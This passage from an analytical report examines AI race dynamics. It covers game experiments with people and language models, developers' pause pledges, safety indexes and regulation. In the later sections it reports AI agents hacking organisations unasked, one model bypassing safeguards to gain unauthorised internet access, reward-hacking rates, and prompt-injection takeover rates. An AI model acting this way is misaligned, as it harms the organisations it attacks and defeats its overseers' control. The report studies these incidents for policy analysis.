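These results are hard to interpret because everyone started level and had the same two speeds, so any gap came only from the players' own choices. To be one step ahead, a player must have been unsafe in two more rounds than the rival. Leaders therefore include more people who tend to be unsafe anyway, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind.

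A trailing player may also make unsafe choices to earn more. An unsafe choice earns 1.4 more than a safe one in the same round, whatever the rival does. A player who loses the race never faces the setback, so someone with no hope of winning can collect the extra income at no risk. This looks the same in the data as a desperate attempt to catch up.

The experiment therefore does not test the prediction that a developer with weaker technology takes more risks. A direct test would randomly give one player a head start or a slower company. The experiment by Hauser and colleagues assigned unequal endowments from the start but did not involve a race. The tournament experiments that Domingos and Han review come closer to a direct test. People in them often take greater risks when they have little chance of winning, though the effect varies with the rules and contestants' past performance.

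### Four strategies

To explain the pattern, Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One is always safe and another is always unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous move and differ only in whether their first choice is safe or unsafe.

If all four strategies are available, being always safe is never an equilibrium. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the cap is 60 per cent and one player is always safe. A rival who is unsafe only in the first round wins by half a step, with a 6.7 per cent chance of a setback. The rival's average payoff is about 103, compared with 59 from being safe throughout and sharing the prize.

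With caps of 10 and 60 per cent, the equilibrium strategies are to always play unsafe or to start unsafe and then copy the other player. With a cap of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other. A player who does this against an always unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. Over nine rounds, this player collects 16.6 and faces no setback. Two always unsafe players tie for first place but average only 6.8 each, so a player facing an always unsafe rival does better by falling behind than by tying.

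The model predicts a much sharper response to risk than people showed. In the reconstruction by Pham and colleagues, if players reliably copy more successful strategies, unsafe play falls from 98 per cent with a cap of 60 per cent to 2 per cent with a cap of 90 per cent. Participants played unsafely about 56 per cent of the time under both caps. Domingos and Han get closer to the data by making imitation very unreliable. In their best-fitting version, a player who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 more switches to it only 62 per cent of the time.

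They also chose the four strategies after seeing how people had played. The fit shows that copying a rival, with a lot of random variation, could produce the observed behaviour, but it is not an independent test of that explanation.

### Attitudes to risk

A single choice between gambles, with less than £1.50 at stake, did not predict how people played this particular game. An appetite for risk could still matter in an AI race.

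The game's payoffs may partly explain why the gambles did not predict choices. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who is always safe gets about 5.4, while a player who is always unsafe gets 68 unless there is a setback. With a cap of 60 per cent, the unsafe player has a 40 per cent chance of getting 68, which even a cautious person might prefer to a certain 5.4. With a cap of 90 per cent, the chance is only 10 per cent, so caution should matter more. The gambles did not predict choices at that cap either, which makes the null result more informative.

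But the losses were small and fell only on players who took risks. In a typical race, a setback cost the winner at most about £2.40. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a reckless developer endangers everyone. Choices between small gambles cannot show how people would weigh victory against a disaster of that kind. Everyone in the experiment also knew the size of the risk, so the experiment could not test what happens when developers disagree about the danger.

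The experiment shows that people don't need an unusual taste for risk to cut corners in a race. Under every cap, more than half of the choices were unsafe, and people who had chosen a guaranteed 28 behaved much like those who had chosen the coin toss.

### Language models in the same race

Language models are cheaper to study than people, and researchers increasingly use them as players in games. Pham and colleagues had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race, each 30 times against a copy of itself.

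A model can return a valid choice without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues first designed a comprehension test. They gave it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, and collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
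| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could repeat the rules but usually lost track of the race. Its choices also depended on irrelevant details. In one test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the same game in different stories. Changing the story altered the rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points, but only when P stood for safe.

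The seven models are newer than the one in the test and may follow the game better. Without a similar test of each, though, it isn't clear whether their choices reflect strategy or confusion.

In the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. The next table shows how five of the models responded to the cap on risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

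| Player | Unsafe play, cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Averages hide some of the largest differences. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in 33 per cent of its early choices overall, but in almost all of them when the cap was 10 per cent and almost none when the risk was high. This may be sensible, because two players who are always unsafe do better than two who are always safe when the cap is below about 13 per cent.

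GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices nearly as often as people in the early rounds, 54 per cent of the time compared with 56, but appeared to respond to different things. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's choices and measured how much each feature of the race contributed to the predictions. The rival's last move contributed 48 per cent for people, 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, although Claude made unsafe choices only 22 per cent of the time. These shares are tentative because the predictions for both people and GPT-5.4-nano were only slightly better than guessing.

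People also differed more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

### Cooperation between copies

Other experiments suggest that language models are inclined to cooperate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds that models tend to cooperate instead of settling on a Nash equilibrium when the prompt covers several rounds and both sides can gain, though its results vary with the prompt and the model.

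The Gemini models' high rates of unsafe play do not necessarily contradict this. In the race, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, two unsafe players earn more each round than two safe ones, and the losses from their risk-taking come only at the end. A model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore play unsafely in the race.

Playing against a copy is also a special case, because two agents built on the same model may in effect make one decision twice, whereas rival companies decide separately. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives agents a score for how similarly they behave, and finds that cooperation emerges as the score rises. Races between copies also treat developers as identical, so they cannot show how a cautious developer would respond to a reckless one.

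### Races with three to five models

Pham and colleagues also ran the game with three, four and five players, but only with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, each again playing against copies of itself. GPT-5-nano was unsafe about 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84 and 87 per cent of the time, whatever the number of players.

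Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of players grew. This is weak evidence about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt. Each combination of model, risk level and number of players was tested in only ten races.

The effect of position depended on the prompt. If the prompt didn't describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. If the prompt described a risk-seeking executive, the figures were 50 and 63 per cent. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal comes from selection, as in the human experiment, because an agent that is often unsafe is more likely to be in the lead.

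Descriptions of the executive had a much larger effect than position. Among the models tested with all six levels of risk-seeking, moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A sentence in a prompt can therefore make the same model play cautiously or recklessly.

This makes such agents weak stand-ins for companies, whose attitude to risk comes from their owners, staff, finances and legal duties rather than from a single instruction. The experiments are more relevant when companies let AI agents negotiate or bid for them, since the agents' own responses then affect the outcome.

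### Role-played races

Role-playing exercises include more of the politics that these games leave out. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that a group of academics has developed since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers have found that the companies usually end up in a race, and that they stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally.

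That behaviour resembles the dishonest type in the models of trust, and it could not show up in a game where players only choose between safe and unsafe moves. But the game's organisers observed it without comparing randomly assigned groups. Players who have heard that AI companies race may also act out what they expect companies to do.

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior US officials who meet in a crisis and recommend a response to the president. The exercises can show how officials reason about a rival, but no one plays the rival and responds to them.

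One of the scenarios, Two Moonshots, combines a Chinese AI programme with a US company that asks its government for support. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants found they had to judge whether the technical claims behind both were true. The company has a reason to exaggerate the threat or its own prospects, so a government may learn about a capability gap from a source with an interest in the answer.

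Two runs of another tabletop exercise come closer to testing unequal developers. In one, a US government that took the danger very seriously proposed an international pause. China accepted because without a deal the United States would probably have won the race. In the other, China took the danger seriously and the United States did not. China had less computing power and less influence over other countries, so it had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and refused to slow down, and no pause followed.

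The contrast fits the earlier result that a follower has little leverage over a leader that does not fear a race. However, each version was run only once, and play began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. One person involved thought a bolder Chinese team might have done better by pressing for a deal earlier.

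## How the frontier developers differ in practice

The models treat each developer's capability, attitude to risk, honesty and influence as known. Outsiders can roughly measure real developers' capability, but they have to infer the rest from what companies say and do. A company may delay an AI system because it fears a catastrophe, because it wants to avoid lawsuits or because the system isn't ready, and all three look the same from outside.

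### Capability and the behaviour of models

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level on two indexes that each combine the results of many tests into a single capability score. According to the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch AI's index and was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index.

Several models predict strong pressure to race when rivals are this close, but nobody knows how to convert three index points into the capability gap that Roussel and colleagues use. Systems with equal scores can also differ in usefulness. After spending more time with Astra, Zvi judged in *AI #197* that it had gained intelligence but become less useful in many ways.

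These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had helped develop an algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underpins two major encryption standards. Developers therefore do important work with models that rivals can't see. Fudenberg and Koh assume this too when they add a delay between building and deploying a model.

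Other developers are further behind. Zvi assumes that American firms' closed models have a large lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Whether that lead makes the race safer depends on how much harm a weaker system can do, and open-weight models tend to be easier to misuse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of risks from AI agents that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December. One of its tests hides malicious instructions in material that a model has to process. Within 15 attacks, such instructions took over Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time.

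This fits Stafford and colleagues' assumption that a follower's technology can be more dangerous than the leader's. It does not show that Nvidia cares less about safety, since open-weight models are harder to protect. Anyone running a model on their own computers can remove any filters its maker placed around it.

Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. The rates were 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's model did worst of these four, although a different Google model had the best result on hidden instructions. A race model that gives each developer a single safety level leaves out this variation.

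A low rate of reward hacking is also weak evidence of how much risk a developer will accept. Customers don't want a model that only pretends to finish its work, so even a developer that cared only about sales would try to fix the problem.

### Pledges to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

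The condition fits the prediction that a developer with a large lead has room to be careful. But if both leading developers adopted it, neither would have to pause while they were close together, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be strongest. If one pulled far enough ahead that it had to pause, the other could catch up, and the obligation would lapse.

It is unclear from the clause why Anthropic wrote it. A cautious company might include it because it believed that pausing alone would only hand the lead to someone more reckless, while a company that wanted to race might include it because it expected the condition to be met rarely.

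Other developers have made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone when their models approach dangerous limits. Some now refer to what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

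In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute points out that each proposal depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify. None committed to stopping first. They also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

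In a threshold model, these developers all wait for others, so adoption never starts. They may be conditional cooperators who sincerely want a joint pause, but a developer that preferred to race could safely make the same offer to pause if it expected the conditions never to be met.

### Pauses and delays in autumn 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

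He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second would be legally difficult and need government support, which matches Barrett's point that firms can't rely on a contract where cooperation is illegal.

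*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Letting evaluators in is a more credible signal than endorsing a slowdown, because it burdens developers who cheat more than honest ones.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported that month. He also said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, so a developer can oppose a general slowdown and still be cautious about its own product. Zuckerberg may think that the danger is smaller than others think or that each company can manage it alone, or he may want Meta to catch up.

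OpenAI paused work in response to specific problems. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported at the time. In September, it stopped training its most powerful models after one bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 28 September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Users were trying GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks later.

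These pauses are consistent with a developer lowering its estimate of its own system's safety when it sees new evidence, which in Tan's model makes it less eager to deploy first. But a company with no fear of catastrophe might also have paused, because a model that breaks into other people's computers exposes the company to lawsuits and puts off customers. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Nobody outside the company can tell how large that disadvantage was, or whether the model would have been ready sooner without the pause.

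The case of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that the models are wrong to treat a developer as a single decision-maker. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety group. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Two companies may therefore act differently even when their researchers agree about the danger, because those researchers have different powers.

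### A delay without an incident

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November until at least January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and reports on the essay describe the delay as a choice to meet a higher safety standard. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic planned to use the delay. The company had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

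Anthropic did not have a clear lead by public measures when it announced the delay, so its February policy does not explain the delay. The delay is better evidence of caution than a conditional pledge would be, because Anthropic acted without waiting for a rival. It is also consistent with Anthropic being very concerned about losing control of its models, or expecting other developers to follow its example.

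Less flattering explanations are also possible. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, so it could more easily afford to wait. Fixing its security also protects its trade secrets. And a company that wants laws to slow its rivals has a reason to show that it is willing to slow down too.

How much such a delay raises a rival's trust depends on how likely the rival thinks a dishonest company would be to delay for other reasons. Suppose the rival initially puts the probability that Anthropic is honest at 0.3 and thinks an honest company would delay 90 per cent of the time. If it thinks a dishonest company would delay 60 per cent of the time, its trust rises to 0.39. If it thinks a dishonest company would delay only 30 per cent of the time, its trust rises to 0.56. In the earlier example, where restraint requires trust of 0.4, the rival would hold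 back only in the second case.

Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. In the same essay, he proposed that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

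The voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he would impose on everybody, though the two might not apply to exactly the same models. A developer would behave this way if it wanted more restraint than it could sustain alone. This behavior does not show whether the company is in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, because in both games each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race.

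OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. It also calls for shared standards, so that a company that takes more time over safety does not lose out to faster competitors. OpenAI says it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Its proposal would reduce that uncertainty, but a developer might support common rules and still break them if nobody could check.

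Amodei also expresses two attitudes towards rivals in his essays. In September, he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which treats the danger as shared. In November, he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The second argument resembles Tan's saviour premium, in which a developer hurries because it trusts itself more than its rival. The same company can therefore be willing to slow down alongside domestic competitors but not if it thinks a foreign state would benefit.

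### Does one company's example spread?

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect with customers and the media.

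This is close to the network models, in which developers imitate a successful neighbour. Rivals also have a selfish reason to copy, since they lose talented staff if they don't. A practice that attracts staff can spread this way, but a long delay in training might not, because it could drive away researchers who want to work on the newest models.

Amodei acknowledges that a company can influence others more strongly when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company that isn't in the lead still has some influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks this last point weakens the case for racing to the front. Zvi also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get a job at Anthropic, so rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

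The evidence for this influence is mostly Amodei's own account. Altman's pledge on evaluators, made soon after Anthropic's, is the clearest recent example. But OpenAI had just been through a serious incident and might have let evaluators in anyway, so the timing does not prove it was following Anthropic.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The AI Safety Index is the most detailed independent comparison of developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes it twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts reviewed 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

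| Developer | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | No |

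The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey have the four lowest scores. Secretive companies may be less careful, but the scoring method also produces part of the pattern, because answering the survey is one of the indicators and reviewers had less evidence about companies that did not answer. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which releases open-weight models, objected that the framework does not suit its way of developing models.

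The overall score does not measure honesty. Only one of the 37 indicators concerns companies' commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and others cover matters such as watermarks and military use. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. A developer could keep every promise and still score badly because it had promised little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

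A finding of the institute's that bears more directly on honesty is that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The institute therefore considers stated commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do. This supports the assumption that promises alone should not change a rival's trust, but the finding depends on the panel's judgement of what counts as a difference. The evidence also predates the pauses and most of the disclosures of the summer and autumn.

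### Revised policies, missed deadlines and broken promises

Anthropic published the revision that removed its pause pledge before any case had publicly arisen in which the pledge would have applied. A developer that withdraws a pledge because others are racing is acting as an honest type would in the models of trust, but a dishonest developer that made the pledge when it was easy to keep and withdrew it when it became hard to keep would look the same. Either way, a pledge that a company can withdraw gives its rivals little reason to slow down.

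A company that misses a deadline, by contrast, leaves its promise unchanged but fails to act on it. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, but the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework in mid-2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not published one either, but they had not signed, so they broke no promise.

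Z.ai may never have meant to keep its promise, may have had too few staff, or may have decided that Chinese regulation made a framework unnecessary. The institute criticises Z.ai for leaving safety largely to government guidance. A framework would have been weak evidence of caution by itself, since the institute judges that some published frameworks lack measurable limits and independent audits.

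The commitment to embedded evaluators comes closest to a broken promise among the recent cases. Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" and reported in November that the work had begun. Zvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have done useful things but have not given evaluators the full access they promised. He attributes this mainly to the expense and trouble of protecting the companies' intellectual property.

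This is one critic's judgement, and the companies never set out a test for employee-like access. The criticism still shows a problem with using inspections as a signal. An honest developer also has secrets that are valuable to competitors, so its reluctance to admit inspectors can look like an attempt to hide a breach.

A company may also fail to report an incident promptly without breaking any specific promise. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which AI models attacked computer systems.

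| Developer | Incident | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI acknowledged responsibility about a week later |
| Anthropic | Hacked three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result in July |
| Meta | Hacked a company during a security test | Meta attributed it in August to a misconfiguration by an outside tester |
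| Google | Hacked three companies in May | Google disclosed it in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |
| Not established | Tried to hack a Canadian government website | The research laboratory Transluce reported it but did not confidently attribute it to OpenAI |

Google's delay of about four months could reflect concealment, a slow investigation, or a belief that the incidents were too minor to announce. Anthropic's disclosure looks more open, but it came nine days after OpenAI's, by which time it had become more embarrassing to be caught with an undisclosed incident.

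These cases are better evidence about detection than about honesty. If a breach becomes known only because a victim or a newspaper finds it, the chance of detection in the models, d, may be low. The Canadian case also illustrates a problem that does not arise in two-player models, which is that when several developers could be responsible, their rivals may know that somebody has broken an agreement but not whom to punish.

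### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei writes that it also encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to embedded evaluation. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

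This makes the formal penalty, P, zero in the earlier condition for deterrence, dP ≥ D − qc. A signatory then complies only if it already has enough reason to, because it fears the danger or trusts the others. The accord's auditors could still help by giving each company better evidence about the rest. The signatures are weak evidence that a company is careful, since a careless company would also have been embarrassed to refuse. The accord also leaves out DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral, which matters if the least careful developer determines the risk.

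The US government has used stronger powers in at least one case. In June, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June. The order shows that a government can stop a leading developer quickly, but not how willing Anthropic is to hold back on its own. It was also not a penalty for breaking a safety commitment.

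Amodei now argues that voluntary action is not enough because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. This argument applies the weakest-link assumption to policy. He would require frontier companies to assess risks when they begin training a model, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block any training run, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk.

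Under a requirement of this kind, unlike under the accord, a careless developer would lose the advantage it hoped to gain. How well the requirement worked would depend on what the auditors could detect. Zvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to manipulate. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, California's frontier AI law, that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks this shows that a company may prepare one document for the law and use another to guide its conduct.

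A company may have an honest reason to keep two documents, such as wanting its own policy to go further than the law without making every part of it legally binding. But if careful and careless companies can submit equally good reports, their rivals can't use audit results to tell them apart. Inspectors who can examine training systems and talk to staff would be harder to deceive, so the dispute over employee-like access matters for mandatory audits too.

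The law would also need to define when a company must stop. Amodei prefers limiting capability to capping computing power. A company could not train or deploy a model above a certain level of capability unless its safety had improved to match. He proposes no figures and would let a qualified government agency set the levels, so it is not yet clear which developers such a rule would restrain first.
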